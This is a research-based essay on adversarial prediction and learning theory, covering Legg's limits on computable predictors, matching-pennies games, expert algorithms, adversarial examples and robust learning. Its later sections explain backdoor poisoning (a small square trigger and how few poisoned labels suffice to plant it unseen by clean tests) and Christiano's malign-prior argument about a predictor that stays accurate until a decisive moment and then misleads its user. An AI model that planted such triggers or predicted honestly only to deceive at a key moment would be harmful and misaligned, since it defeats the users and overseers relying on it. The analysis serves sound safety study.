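The adversary's sequence does not have to be complicated, because the learner's program and a short routine that reverses each prediction are enough to generate it. Every computable predictor p is therefore always wrong on some sequence whose complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant, as Legg (2006) shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

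Such an adversary limits what simple predictors can learn. Legg counts a sequence as learned if, from some point on, all the predictions are right. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant. Suppose a 100-bit predictor could learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits. The sequence that reverses its predictions has a complexity of only about 100 bits, so the predictor should learn it. But the predictor gets every symbol wrong, so no such predictor exists.

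Legg also shows that predictors close to this minimum exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print symbols forever. The predictor has h written into its code. To predict the next symbol, it runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough symbols. It then finds one whose output agrees with the history and predicts the next symbol in that output. Once the history is long enough to tell the h sequences apart, the predictor makes no more mistakes. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits, plus a constant.

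But no algorithm can calculate h for every n. If one could, the predictor would need to store only n, which takes few bits, so it would be much simpler than Legg's theorem allows. The predictor therefore exists, but we have no general way to build it. Legg argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity.

A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning is. But Legg proves that for each n, there is a sequence of complexity roughly n that no predictor much simpler than n bits can learn.

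More computing time does not remove the problem. Reversing one bit takes almost no computation, so the same results hold for complexity measures that account for running time. Randomising the predictions helps only a little. The adversary can calculate the learner's probabilities and choose the less likely label each time, so the learner does no better than it would by tossing a coin.

### Why M escapes computable opponents

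The universal mixture M is not computable, so an adversary limited to algorithms can't run it. The adversary could instead run all programs for a limited time to estimate M roughly, then choose labels that contradict the estimate's predictions. But the labels would then be the output of a program, and M gives weight to every program. If the adversary's program is 500 bits long, M's total error is at most about 347, plus a constant. M eventually learns the labels because the adversary's estimates are too often wrong about what M predicts.

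This argument applies only if the adversary has to work out M's predictions itself. If it somehow received each prediction before choosing the label, a one-line program could contradict M every time. The predictions would give the program information that no algorithm can produce, so the resulting labels would not have to be computable, and the error bound would not apply.

An adversary with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, could calculate M's probabilities to any accuracy and choose the less probable label each time. M would then give the correct label a probability of about one half or less in every round. The adversary could also be said to compute M in the limit, using estimates that converge to the right values with no way to tell how close they are. Sterkenburg notes that Putnam's proof can be repeated with such oracles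 at each higher level of uncomputability, so a more powerful predictor only changes which adversary can defeat it.

### The elusive model and the red herring

Brand and Dowe trace this contest to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who described a predictor and an avoider trying to outguess each other. Scriven used it to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable, since an avoider who can work out the prediction can do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson rejected his conclusion. Their proof depends implicitly on the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. If the predictor and the avoider simulate each other, neither may ever finish.

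Dowe later arrived at the same contest independently. In his first version, the avoider looks at a sequence of whole numbers, finds the best available prediction for the next one, and makes the next number one larger than that prediction. If an algorithm makes these predictions, the avoider's procedure is a short program that generates the whole sequence. After enough numbers, the best inference should identify this program and predict the next number correctly, but the next number is always one more than the prediction.

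Dowe called this the elusive model paradox. It disappears if no algorithm can always find the best prediction, because the avoider's method is then not a program. The paradox therefore offers an alternative to Alan Turing's original proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The red herring sequence is the best sequence for an avoider. Solomonoff independently developed variants of both ideas.

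Dowe and Solomonoff both treated the contest as a game in which only the predictor made choices, because the next bit was always the opposite of its prediction. Brand and Dowe gave the avoider its own strategy, which makes it possible to ask which player has the advantage.

### The iterated matching pennies game

In matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1. The pursuer wins if the bits are equal, and the evader wins if they differ. Brand and Dowe have the players repeat the game forever. Before each round, both players see a record of who won the earlier rounds. A strategy specifies which bit to play after each possible record.

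Let D(N) be the fraction of the first N rounds that the evader wins. The evader's payoff is

½ · (lim inf D(N) + lim sup D(N)),

and the pursuer receives one minus this amount. If D(N) settles down to a limit, the payoff equals the limit. If it swings forever between 0.2 and 0.6, the lim inf is 0.2 and the lim sup is 0.6, so the evader receives 0.4 and the pursuer 0.6. Any finite number of wins or losses has no effect on the payoff. If both players toss fair coins, each receives one half, and neither can do better by changing strategy. A pair of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium.

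Brand and Dowe then limit the players to decidable strategies, meaning those that can be carried out by a program that always finishes. A player may choose among these programs at random before the game starts, but the chosen program is deterministic. Brand and Dowe prove that this game has no equilibrium.

Suppose the evader chooses its program at random, with probabilities fixed in advance. There are only countably many programs, so some finite list contains the evader's choice with probability at least 99%. The pursuer's program can contain this list. It copies the first program on the list until it loses a round, then moves to the second, and so on. If the evader's program is on the list, the pursuer loses a limited number of rounds and wins all the rest. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 0.99, and a longer list would bring it closer to one.

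The evader can do the same to any pursuer by listing the pursuer's likely programs and playing the opposite of each. Whoever chooses second can therefore win almost everything, and no pair of strategies is stable. Brand and Dowe compare this to a game in which the player who names the highest number wins.

The result changes when the players can use recursively enumerable strategies. In these, a program plays 1 by halting and accepting. It plays 0 by halting and rejecting or by running forever. The pursuer now has a strategy that beats every evader:

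1. Number all the programs, starting from zero.
2. Count the rounds lost so far, and call this number d.
3. Run program d on the current record and play whatever it plays.

If the evader is using program x, the pursuer can lose at most x rounds. Each loss moves the pursuer one place down the list of programs, and once it reaches program x, it plays the same bit as the evader in every round. The pursuer's payoff is therefore exactly one.

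The pursuer can use this strategy here because it can list every program without checking whether it finishes. The strategy isn't available when programs must always finish, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that do. The evader can't use the reverse strategy. To contradict a program that plays 0 by running forever, the evader would have to halt and play 1, but it can't always tell that the program will never stop.

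### What the pursuer's win is worth

The pursuer may play 0 in a round by running forever. Someone watching would never find out whether it was playing 0 or was about to play 1. The rules nevertheless score the round by whether the program halts, and add the result to the record for the next round. A real game would need a referee who could solve the halting problem. A classifier that worked this way might never return a label, and its user would not know when to stop waiting.

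If we set a deadline and treated a late answer as a 0, the pursuer would always finish, but an evader with enough time to run the pursuer's program could contradict its answer in every round. The pursuer's guaranteed win therefore depends on having no deadline.

The number of mistakes can also be enormous, as it can for any learner that works through a list. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program could be about 10^30 places down. These mistakes don't affect the payoff because their number is finite.

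### Opponents who do not react

Brand and Dowe call a strategy non-adaptive if its moves depend only on the round number. The opponent has in effect written down all its bits in advance, and the learner must find the pattern. This corresponds to ordinary learning from examples.

Non-adaptive opponents are easier to beat, even if they play 1 exactly when a given program runs forever. A learner that can only run programs can still predict these opponents if it knows how many programs in a group will halt. It runs the group until that many have halted and concludes that the rest will run forever, which it could never observe directly.

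The number of programs that halt in a group of 1,023 can be written in ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find any number from 0 to 1,023. The learner uses one move for each question, running the programs and playing 1 if at least a certain number of them halt. It later gets the answer by looking up that move in the record of earlier rounds. Once the learner has the count, it can predict the opponent's next 1,023 bits. It uses 11 of those rounds to find the count for the next, larger group and wins the other 1,012. As the groups grow, the proportion of rounds it wins approaches one.

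The record shows only who won, so the learner needs a few of the opponent's bits before it can work out its own past moves. Brand and Dowe's learner guesses those bits at random. It also has to try different hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, and it retries each one with new guesses. It succeeds with probability one.

Against a fixed string of bits, the learner can accept losing a few rounds to gain information from its questions. This method fails if the opponent can react, because the questions affect who wins each round, and those results can change what the opponent does next.

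### Low regret on every sequence

An adversary can force any computable learner to be wrong, so we can instead ask that the learner have low regret against every predictor in a chosen pool. The bound on M's regret under logarithmic loss has a version for any such pool, which also holds for every sequence.

Give each predictor i in the pool a starting weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most one. The mixture gives every label sequence at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives it. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

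loss of the mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/w(i)).

A mixture of 1,024 predictors with equal weights therefore loses at most ten bits more than the best of them, even after a million rounds.

Suppose Putnam's adversary attacks the mixture of 1,024 predictors. The adversary always chooses a label to which the mixture gave a probability of one half or less, so the mixture loses at least one bit per round. After a million rounds, the mixture has lost at least a million bits, and every predictor in the pool must have lost at least 999,990. A predictor that gave both labels equal probability in every round would have lost exactly a million. The adversary can therefore defeat the mixture only by choosing labels that no predictor in the pool can predict much better than a coin toss.

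A predictor that contained the adversary's program would have no loss. The bound shows that this predictor can't be in the pool. The adversary's program runs the mixture, which runs every predictor in the pool, so adding this predictor would change the mixture and therefore require a different adversary.

### Why the learner has to randomise

A learner has a harder task if it must choose a single label instead of giving a probability. Suppose the pool has two predictors, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. An adversary can make any deterministic learner wrong in all of 1,000 rounds, but one of the two predictors must be right in at least 500 of them. The learner's regret is then at least 500 mistakes, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

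The learner can avoid this by choosing at random, as long as the adversary must fix each label before seeing the learner's choice for that round. The adversary may still know the learner's program and all its past choices. Poland and Zeugmann, in *Fundamental Research for Knowledge Federation*, describe a method for this setting called follow the perturbed leader. It treats each predictor as an expert and gives it a score equal to its past loss times a learning rate, plus the logarithm of one over its starting weight, minus a fresh random number. The learner follows the expert with the lowest score.

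Without the random number, the learner would always follow the current leader, and an adversary could choose labels that make each new leader wrong. The randomness matters most when several experts have similar scores, which is when an adversary could most easily exploit a learner without it.

The method's expected regret against any expert after T rounds is at most proportional to √T, on any sequence of losses. If the constant were one, the learner would make at most 100 more mistakes than the expert, on average, in 10,000 rounds and at most 1,000 more in a million, so the bound on regret per round would fall from 1% to 0.1%. This is consistent with Legg's result about randomised predictors. The adversary can still make the learner wrong half the time, but then no expert in the pool can be right much more than half the time.

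Poland and Zeugmann note that because expert algorithms don't estimate probabilities, they are likely to predict less well than a Bayesian mixture when good estimates are possible and useful.

### Every program as an expert

*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses all programs on a universal machine as experts. The learner faces an adaptive adversary and sees only the loss of the expert it followed. Experts join the pool gradually, so the learner considers only finitely many at any time. If each program's running time is limited, the whole learner is computable. As the number of rounds grows, its average loss becomes almost as low as that of any program that stays within the limit.

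Putnam's argument still applies to this learner. To calculate the learner's probabilities, the adversary has to run all the experts that the learner runs. A program that predicted the adversary's labels by doing the same would exceed the time limit in every round. The learner would then get about half the labels wrong, but so would the best programs that meet the limit.

Poland and Hutter also consider cases in which the learner's decisions change what the adversary does. Their example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The opponent plays tit for tat, copying the learner's last move. An expert that always betrays looks best if we judge each round separately, because betrayal gains more whatever the opponent does in that round, but following this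 expert leads to endless mutual betrayal. Their learner therefore lets its chosen expert play for increasingly long stretches, so that the results include the opponent's reactions.

The convergence is extremely slow. Poland and Hutter's bound on the average regret falls in proportion to t^(−1/10), so reducing it to a tenth requires 10 billion times as many rounds. They say a better analysis would bring the rate close to t^(−1/3), which would still require about 1,000 times as many. In the version that Poland and Zeugmann describe, a program with weight w joins the pool only after at least w^(−8) rounds. For a 20-bit program, this is 2^160, or about 10^48 rounds. They acknowledge that the algorithm is far from practical.

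The bound is this large partly because the learner gets limited feedback. In ordinary online classification, the learner sees the true label and can check what every expert would have predicted. Poland and Hutter note that the regret then usually depends on the best expert's complexity, a small number for a 20-bit program, rather than on a large power of one over its weight. But if the adversary changes its future inputs or labels in response to the learner, the learner can't tell from the record what would have happened under another expert. Poland and Zeugmann think impractically large bounds may be unavoidable in general for such problems.

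### Does the prior already contain its adversaries?

An adversary whose labels are computable poses no special problem for Solomonoff induction, since M learns those labels like any other computable pattern. An informal defence of Solomonoff induction is the broader claim that no adversary poses a special problem, because an adversary is just another program and the prior includes every program.

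Even so, no single limit on errors covers all adversaries. An adversary with a longer program can cause more errors before M learns to predict it. For example, a program can contain a million random labels, and M can't predict those much better than chance. The error bound also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, so an adversary who needs only one serious mistake may succeed long before M has learned anything useful.

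An adversary who can compute M's predictions in the limit is not among M's hypotheses, and M will always be wrong about such an adversary. M's regret bound still holds, though, so if M loses at least about one bit per round, every computable predictor must too, apart from a constant. The adversary's labels are as unpredictable to any algorithm as coin tosses, so M's failure here is not a reason to prefer a computable method.

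The defence is much weaker for any learner we could build. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computable approximation behaves like the Solomonoff prior in the long run. An approximation that stops each program after a certain time leaves out adversaries that need longer, including those that run the approximation. It will never learn to predict these adversaries, although M eventually would. Whether a real learner can withstand an adversary therefore depends on whether the adversary knows the learner's program and has enough computing power to run it. Randomising the predictions limits the damage only if the adversary can't foresee the random choices.

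A similar difficulty arises when two universal predictors try to predict each other. Each predictor's behaviour depends on its own version of M, so that behaviour may not be computable, and the other predictor's prior may then give it no weight. The usual proof that the predictions converge requires the prior to give positive weight to what is really happening, a condition researchers call a grain of truth.

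*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by widening the set of hypotheses. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs consult the same oracle. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle can answer at random. Each agent starts from a Solomonoff prior over whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as the other agents' actions. The paper shows that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

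No algorithm can compute a reflective oracle, so this method is only a theoretical ideal. Consistent predictions also do not guarantee that either agent wins. In matching pennies, two such players could each correctly predict that the other will play 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each would win half the rounds.

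## Does a preference for simple rules protect against altered inputs and poisoned data?

A preference for simple rules protects a classifier against errors that take many bits to describe, but not against shortcuts. An attacker can exploit a shortcut the learner has already adopted by altering inputs, or plant a new one by corrupting the training data.

### Robust error

Ordinary error is the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input. Robust error is the probability that it mislabels a random input or some slightly altered version of that input. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, define it for a true rule f, a learned classifier h and a largest permitted change ε. If X is a random input and ‖z‖ is the size of a change z, the robust error of h is

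P(there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε and h(X + z) ≠ f(X + z)).

When ε is zero, this is the ordinary error. In the proofs, an error means that h(X + z) differs from the label of X itself, so a robust classifier has to give the same correct label to everything within distance ε of a typical input.

A classifier can have a low ordinary error and a high robust error. Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 random bits, and the true label doesn't depend on the last ten. A classifier labels every string correctly except those that end in ten ones, so its ordinary error is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. But an attacker who can change up to ten bits can make any string end in ten ones without changing its true label, so the robust error is 100%.

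Random noise would rarely reveal this flaw. Even replacing the last ten bits with coin tosses would cause an error only once in 1,024 attempts on average. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) describes classifiers that tolerate large random changes but fail under much smaller adversarial ones.

The bound of K(f) mistakes from online learning doesn't limit robust error, because it covers only mistakes on the inputs that the learner receives, not on other inputs near them. A learner could label a thousand strings correctly even if every one of them is a few bits away from one that it mislabels. Mistakes on altered inputs count towards the bound only if those inputs arrive during online learning with their true labels, which a classifier already in use doesn't get.

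### A fragile rule with a head start

A preference for simplicity can favour a fragile rule, as an example with invented code lengths shows. A classifier must sort photographs into two classes, and in every clean training photograph one corner pixel happens to be dark for class 1 and light for class 0. A 40-bit rule reads this pixel, while a 60-bit rule uses the shape of the object and gives the same answer after small changes to the photograph.

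The prior weights are 2^(−40) and 2^(−60), so the pixel rule starts with 2^20 (about a million) times as much weight. Training on more clean photographs doesn't change this ratio because both rules label all of them correctly. The learner therefore follows the pixel rule, and an attacker can reverse its answer by changing one pixel.

If the rules allow no errors, one altered photograph with its true label is enough to rule out the pixel rule. If each rule gives a label a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, each such photograph multiplies the shape rule's odds by nine, so seven are enough to overcome the pixel rule's head start. If the chance is one in a hundred, the factor is 99 and four are enough.

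Other shortcuts may remain, such as a 41-bit rule that depends on a different pixel. If the shape rule is the true one, the learner still makes at most 60 mistakes in total. But it can only learn from altered inputs that somebody shows it. Adversarial training, a common defence, adds altered copies of the training examples with their true labels.

The preference for simplicity protects against arbitrary flaws. Suppose a rule agrees with the shape rule except on one photograph that takes 10,000 bits to describe. The exception makes the rule about 10,000 bits longer, so the rule has about 2^(−10,000) times the weight of the shape rule. The learner will almost never adopt such an error without evidence for it. An exception such as "ends in ten ones" has a much shorter description, so the learner is correspondingly more likely to adopt it.

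### Enough examples, but too much computation

Bubeck and his co-authors consider four explanations for why all known classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples in 2018. A robust classifier might not exist, finding one might take too much data, finding one might take too much computation, or researchers might not have found the right algorithm yet.

People seem to classify images robustly with few errors, which suggests that robust classifiers exist. Learning one can take more data than learning an ordinary classifier, however. Bubeck and colleagues cite a result by Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors about telling apart two clusters of points in d dimensions. A single example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs at least on the order of √d examples. For 10,000 dimensions, that is about 100 times as many, ignoring a constant factor.

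But the number of examples doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose a finite list F of candidate classifiers contains one with robust error at most δ for every task that might arise. The learner takes random examples from each class, calculates every candidate's robust error on them, and picks the candidate whose robust error on its worse class is lowest. To get a robust error of at most δ + δ′ with probability at least 2/3, it needs a number of examples per class proportional to

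((δ + δ′)/δ′²) · log |F|.

There are at most 2^60 self-delimiting programs of up to 60 bits. If one of them has no robust error and we want a robust error of at most 1%, the expression gives about 4,200 examples, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Allowing programs of up to 120 bits only doubles the number of examples, but it multiplies the number of candidates to check by 2^60, or about 10^18, so the learner may need exponential time.

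The result assumes that the training examples are independent random draws from the same distributions as the test inputs, that the attacker can alter only the test inputs, and that a robust classifier exists. If there are infinitely many possible tasks, a finite number of them must approximate all the others. Bubeck and colleagues show that this holds when a neural network of limited size can approximately generate each class of inputs. The number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in that network times its number of layers.

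An inductor with unlimited computing time could carry out this search, but Solomonoff induction as it stands scores each rule on the inputs it has seen, not on their altered versions. In the photograph example, it would keep the pixel rule after any number of clean examples. A learner that scored rules by robust error would reject the pixel rule at the first photograph, because changing one pixel makes that rule wrong. But it would have to know in advance which changes leave the label the same, and a preference for short programs doesn't provide that information.

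### A task that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues also construct a task on which efficient learning fails. It uses two distributions over the real numbers that have the same average, variance and higher moments, up to some limit, as an ordinary bell curve. Each distribution puts almost all its probability on narrow bands, and the bands of one lie between the bands of the other. A learner who knows where the bands are can tell the distributions apart, but a learner who measures only averages and similar statistics can't distinguish them from each other or from the bell curve.

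The construction hides these distributions in a high-dimensional space. In a few secret directions, examples of class 0 follow one banded distribution and those of class 1 follow the other. In the remaining directions, both classes follow the bell curve. The small gaps in the secret directions combine to put the two classes far apart, so a robust classifier exists.

Finally, every input gets one more coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. An ordinary learner can solve the task just by reading this coordinate. An attacker who may change inputs by more than ρ can make it useless, so a robust learner has to find the secret directions.

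Bubeck and colleagues prove that robust learning is hard in the statistical query model, where the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, it can query the average value of any function of the labelled examples that takes values between 0 and 1, and each answer has a small error. Many standard methods work this way, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks. In d dimensions, robust learning needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even when the answers are extremely precise. With unlimited time, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough.

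This model does not cover some algorithms, such as one that gives each input the label of its nearest neighbour among the examples. The published version of the paper, by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), adds another task that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn robustly if a cryptographic assumption holds. Both tasks are artificial. The 2018 paper says the most important open question for its thesis is whether a similar result can be proved for natural data, and notes that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

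Unlimited computing power alone would not make Solomonoff induction robust on the hidden-directions task. The fragile rule, which reads the extra coordinate, is very short. The robust rule has to specify the secret directions, which takes a number of bits that grows as a power of d, so the fragile rule starts with more weight. The fragile rule is also always right on clean examples, while the robust rule is occasionally wrong, so no number of clean examples would make Solomonoff induction favor the robust rule.

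### When no algorithm can learn robustly

Bubeck's exponential-time learner has to calculate each candidate's robust error. If an input has infinitely many altered versions, this error may be uncomputable. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies learning in such cases.

A class of rules is computably learnable if an algorithm can take enough random examples and, with high probability, output a computable classifier whose error is close to the lowest in the class. A class is robustly learnable if some learner achieves the same for robust error, even if no algorithm can carry it out. At least one class has both properties, but no algorithm can robustly learn it.

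The construction uses three inputs, A, B and C. A makes up half of the examples and B makes up a sixth, both with label 1. C makes up the remaining third and has label 0. The attacker can always change C into B. They can also change A into any odd number, and C into any odd number that encodes a proof of a certain logical formula. It is easy to check whether any single change is allowed, because a program can check whether a given proof is correct.

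If the formula has no proof, the best classifier labels B as 0. It gets B wrong, but A and C are safe from the attacker, so its robust error is 1/6. If the formula has a proof, the attacker can change A and C into the same odd number, so no classifier can protect both. The best classifier then leaves C unprotected and labels B as 1, for a robust error of 1/3. In either case, choosing the other label for B adds at least 1/6 to the robust error. A learner that reliably came within less than 1/6 of the best robust error would therefore reveal, by its label for B, whether the formula has a proof. Every formula has such a set of three inputs, and no algorithm can determine for every formula whether it has a proof.

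This example needs an agnostic setting, in which no classifier in the class has to be perfect. Gourdeau and co-authors also give an example in which the class always contains a perfect robust classifier, but no algorithm can find one because it would have to work out which of two programs halts. That result applies only to a learner whose output must belong to the class. In this example, a learner without that restriction can output a classifier that runs one of the programs for a limited time before labelling each altered input, so the learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether that program halts.

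Gourdeau and colleagues show that an algorithm can sometimes learn a class of rules robustly even though no algorithm can calculate the robust error of every rule in it. They also describe a class where this calculation is always possible, but no algorithm can reliably find a nearly optimal rule within the class.

All these constructions depend on inputs for which no algorithm can tell when it has found every permitted change. Digital images don't have this problem because each has a finite number of altered versions, but that number is very large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by at most one step gives about 3^3072 versions, which is more than 1,400 digits long.

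### Poisoned labels, counted in bits

We can analyse corrupted training data by comparing how many bits different explanations of the data need. The calculations here use invented code lengths for illustration and leave out small overheads, such as the bits needed to state how many labels are false.

Suppose the true rule takes 60 bits and an attacker changes the labels of any ten of 1,000 training examples. A learner that keeps only rules that fit the data perfectly will reject the true rule at the first false label. But a program can contain the true rule and a list of exceptions. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten examples from 1,000, so the list takes log₂ of that number, or about 78 bits. The whole program takes about 138 bits and still labels every other input correctly.

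A learner can also use rules that allow for some errors. A version of the true rule that gives each wrong label a probability of 1% needs about 81 bits to encode the 1,000 labels, nearly the same number as the list. Either way, the arbitrary false labels delay learning but don't lead the learner to a false pattern.

Now suppose the attacker adds a small white square to ten training photographs of class 0 and labels them all 1. Listing the exceptions still takes 78 bits, but a program can instead assign every photograph with the square to class 1. If this rule takes 25 bits, the program's total length is 85 bits rather than 138, so its prior weight is 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, times that of the program with the list. The attacker can later add the square to any photograph and get the label 1.

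The square predicts the label in every training example that contains it, so the learner has read its data correctly. Testing the classifier on clean photographs won't reveal the problem, because the trigger rule agrees with the true rule on every photograph without the square. A photograph with the square, correctly labeled 0, would refute the trigger rule, but to supply one the defender would have to know or guess the trigger.

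The attacker doesn't need many examples:

| Poisoned examples among 1,000 | Cost of listing them | Cost of the trigger | Cheaper explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 25 bits | list |
| 2 | 19 bits | 25 bits | list |
| 3 | 27 bits | 25 bits | trigger |
| 10 | 78 bits | 25 bits | trigger |
| 20 | 138 bits | 25 bits | trigger |

A more complicated trigger would need more poisoned examples. A 70-bit trigger, for instance, takes fewer bits than the list once there are nine. The preference for simplicity therefore means the attacker must use either a simple trigger, which a defender might notice, or more poisoned examples.

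An attacker can also strengthen a wrong rule that is already simple. Suppose a 40-bit shortcut disagrees with the 60-bit true rule on ten of the 1,000 training examples. With correct labels, the shortcut needs about 118 bits, including 78 for its ten exceptions, while the true rule needs only 60. If the attacker changes four of those ten labels to match the shortcut, the true rule has four exceptions and needs about 95 bits, while the shortcut has six and needs about 90. The learner now prefers the shortcut, even though the true rule still agrees with more of the labels. If the two rules were equally long, the attacker would have to change six labels.

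### Trying to gain robustness by raising complexity

In 2019, Hazar Yueksel, Kush Varshney and Brian Kingsbury tried to derive a more robust classifier from Kolmogorov complexity. The US patent *Input encoding for classifier generalization* (2024), which lists their paper as an earlier disclosure, describes the theory and experiments.

The theory measures how far a learned classifier C̃ is from the target classifier C by the normalised information distance,

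max(K(C | C̃), K(C̃ | C)) / max(K(C), K(C̃)),

where K(C | C̃) is the length of the shortest program that produces C when given C̃. The training data cover only part of what the classifier will meet in use, so the patent treats the learned classifier as an incomplete version of the target and therefore less complex. It concludes that learning should raise the complexity of the classifier until it reaches that of the target. Since K isn't computable, the patent replaces it with the size of the output of an ordinary compression program.

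The argument has a gap, because a function restricted to some of its inputs can be more complex than the whole function. For example, the rule that labels every input 0 is simple, but a program that gives this label only on an irregular set of inputs, and no label elsewhere, has to describe that set.

The method makes the learned classifier more complex by giving the network up to 32 encoded versions of each image, all the same size as the original, along with the original itself. A telecommunications encoder turns the eight bits of each colour value into nine, then uses a table to turn those nine into twelve. The table differs from one encoding to the next. An attacker can alter only the original image, and the encoder then processes the altered image.

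The experiments used VGG-11 and VGG-16, two standard image-recognition networks. With strong random noise, a VGG-11 network with 32 encodings labelled 61.15% of the images correctly, compared with 21.49% for the ordinary network. The encodings lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.54% to 90.19%. The experiments also tested VGG-16 on adversarial changes made by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. With 32 encodings and no adversarial training, VGG-16 labelled 30.19% of the images correctly when the changes were no larger than 0.03. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.38%, down from 94.15%.

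When the researchers filled the extra input channels with identical copies of the image, the network became no more robust to noise or to adversarial changes, so the extra channels alone don't explain the improvement. But the researchers chose the encodings arbitrarily, so the experiments show that encoding helped, not that the complexity criterion can pick out good encodings. The encoder also works on individual bits, which can make it hard for a gradient-based attack to find the best change, and an attack designed for this encoder might do better. The network did resist one attack that uses no gradients, keeping an accuracy of about 50% at a distance where the ordinary network's had fallen to zero.

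### When networks switch from one shortcut to another

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines how the amount of data affects which rule a neural network learns. It compares networks with an ideal learner that follows the minimum description length principle, choosing the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode the rule and the labels given that rule.

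Encoding the labels takes more bits as the number of examples grows, while the length of the rule stays fixed. A longer rule is therefore preferred once it saves more bits on the labels than it adds in length. If a robust rule is 20 bits longer than a shortcut and saves 0.05 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description after 400 examples. If both rules fit the data equally well, as in the corner-pixel example, the shortcut is preferred however many examples there are.

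Marty and co-authors tested this by having networks sort images of handwritten digits into those below and above 5. The shape of the digit determined the label, apart from some added noise. Its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. A watermark in the rightmost column of pixels could also predict the label well, but only for a network that had memorised many different patterns. The researchers trained new networks on datasets of different sizes, then shuffled one clue at a time to see how much the accuracy fell.

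In the colour experiment, networks trained on few examples relied on colour, but with more examples they relied on shape, which made them more robust to a change in the colours. In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape peaked at a medium amount of data, and networks trained on larger datasets used the watermarks instead. A larger collection of watermark patterns is harder to learn, so the theory predicts a later switch. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the versions.

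The watermark is the closest thing in these experiments to a poisoning trigger, although nobody planted false labels. The networks came to rely on it once there was enough data for it to save more bits than it took to learn, as the bit counts for triggers would suggest. But Marty and colleagues changed how the clues correlated with the labels and did not search for the small change to each image that would do the most damage. The results therefore support a link between description length and which shortcut the networks learn, but they don't measure robust error.

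Their measure of simplicity also differs from Kolmogorov complexity. They estimate the length of a rule from how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn it, so a simple rule is one the network learns quickly. A rule with a very short program could count as complex by this measure if the network needed many examples to learn it. The close match shows that which clues a network relies on depends on how quickly it can learn each one separately and how well each predicts the labels. It is weaker evidence about how a learner that weights rules by the length of their shortest programs would behave.

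## Can hypotheses inside the prior act as adversaries?

A program that follows the true rule except on one unusual input normally needs extra bits to specify that input. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a kind of program that could do without those bits. It simulates a whole universe, and intelligent beings who evolve there decide when to give a wrong answer. Christiano argued that such programs might make the universal prior, the set of weights behind M, "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in detail.

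### The argument

Suppose someone uses M to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data runs the laws of our universe and reads off what happens at one keyboard. The laws may be short, but picking out that keyboard from everything else in the universe takes many bits. Another program runs a different universe, perhaps a simpler one, until intelligent life appears, and then reads its output from a spot that the inhabitants control. If the inhabitants work out what the person will type and write it there, this program fits the data too. At a moment that matters to them, they write something else, such as a prediction that leads the user to build a machine the inhabitants designed.

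The argument needs all of these premises:

1. M ignores running time, so a program loses no weight by simulating a universe for billions of years.
2. Some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of these beings care about other universes and think that influencing users of M is worth the computing power.
4. They can control a spot in their universe that takes few bits to specify.
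5. They can predict the user's data well enough to match it until the important moment.
6. Their program is about as short as the best honest program, or shorter.
7. A wrong prediction can do lasting harm before the user finds out the true answer.

Xu argues that a program can predict accurately and then switch without anyone writing the switch into it. The switch follows from the beings' plans, which follow from the laws and starting conditions of their universe. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that never switches.

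Xu also estimates the length of such a program. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off, take about 4 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that 8 bytes could specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and that 2 more could say where to read the output. He puts the total at about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest, since nobody has found a pattern that produces intelligent life.

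The beings can gain more weight by targeting fewer cases. Xu supposes that they target only the one universe in a million, or in a billion, whose version of M gives their own universe a short description. They might also target only the one decision in a thousand that is important. Ignoring everything else would multiply their weight on the remaining cases by about 2^30 to 2^40, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

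### Do these programs outweigh the honest ones?

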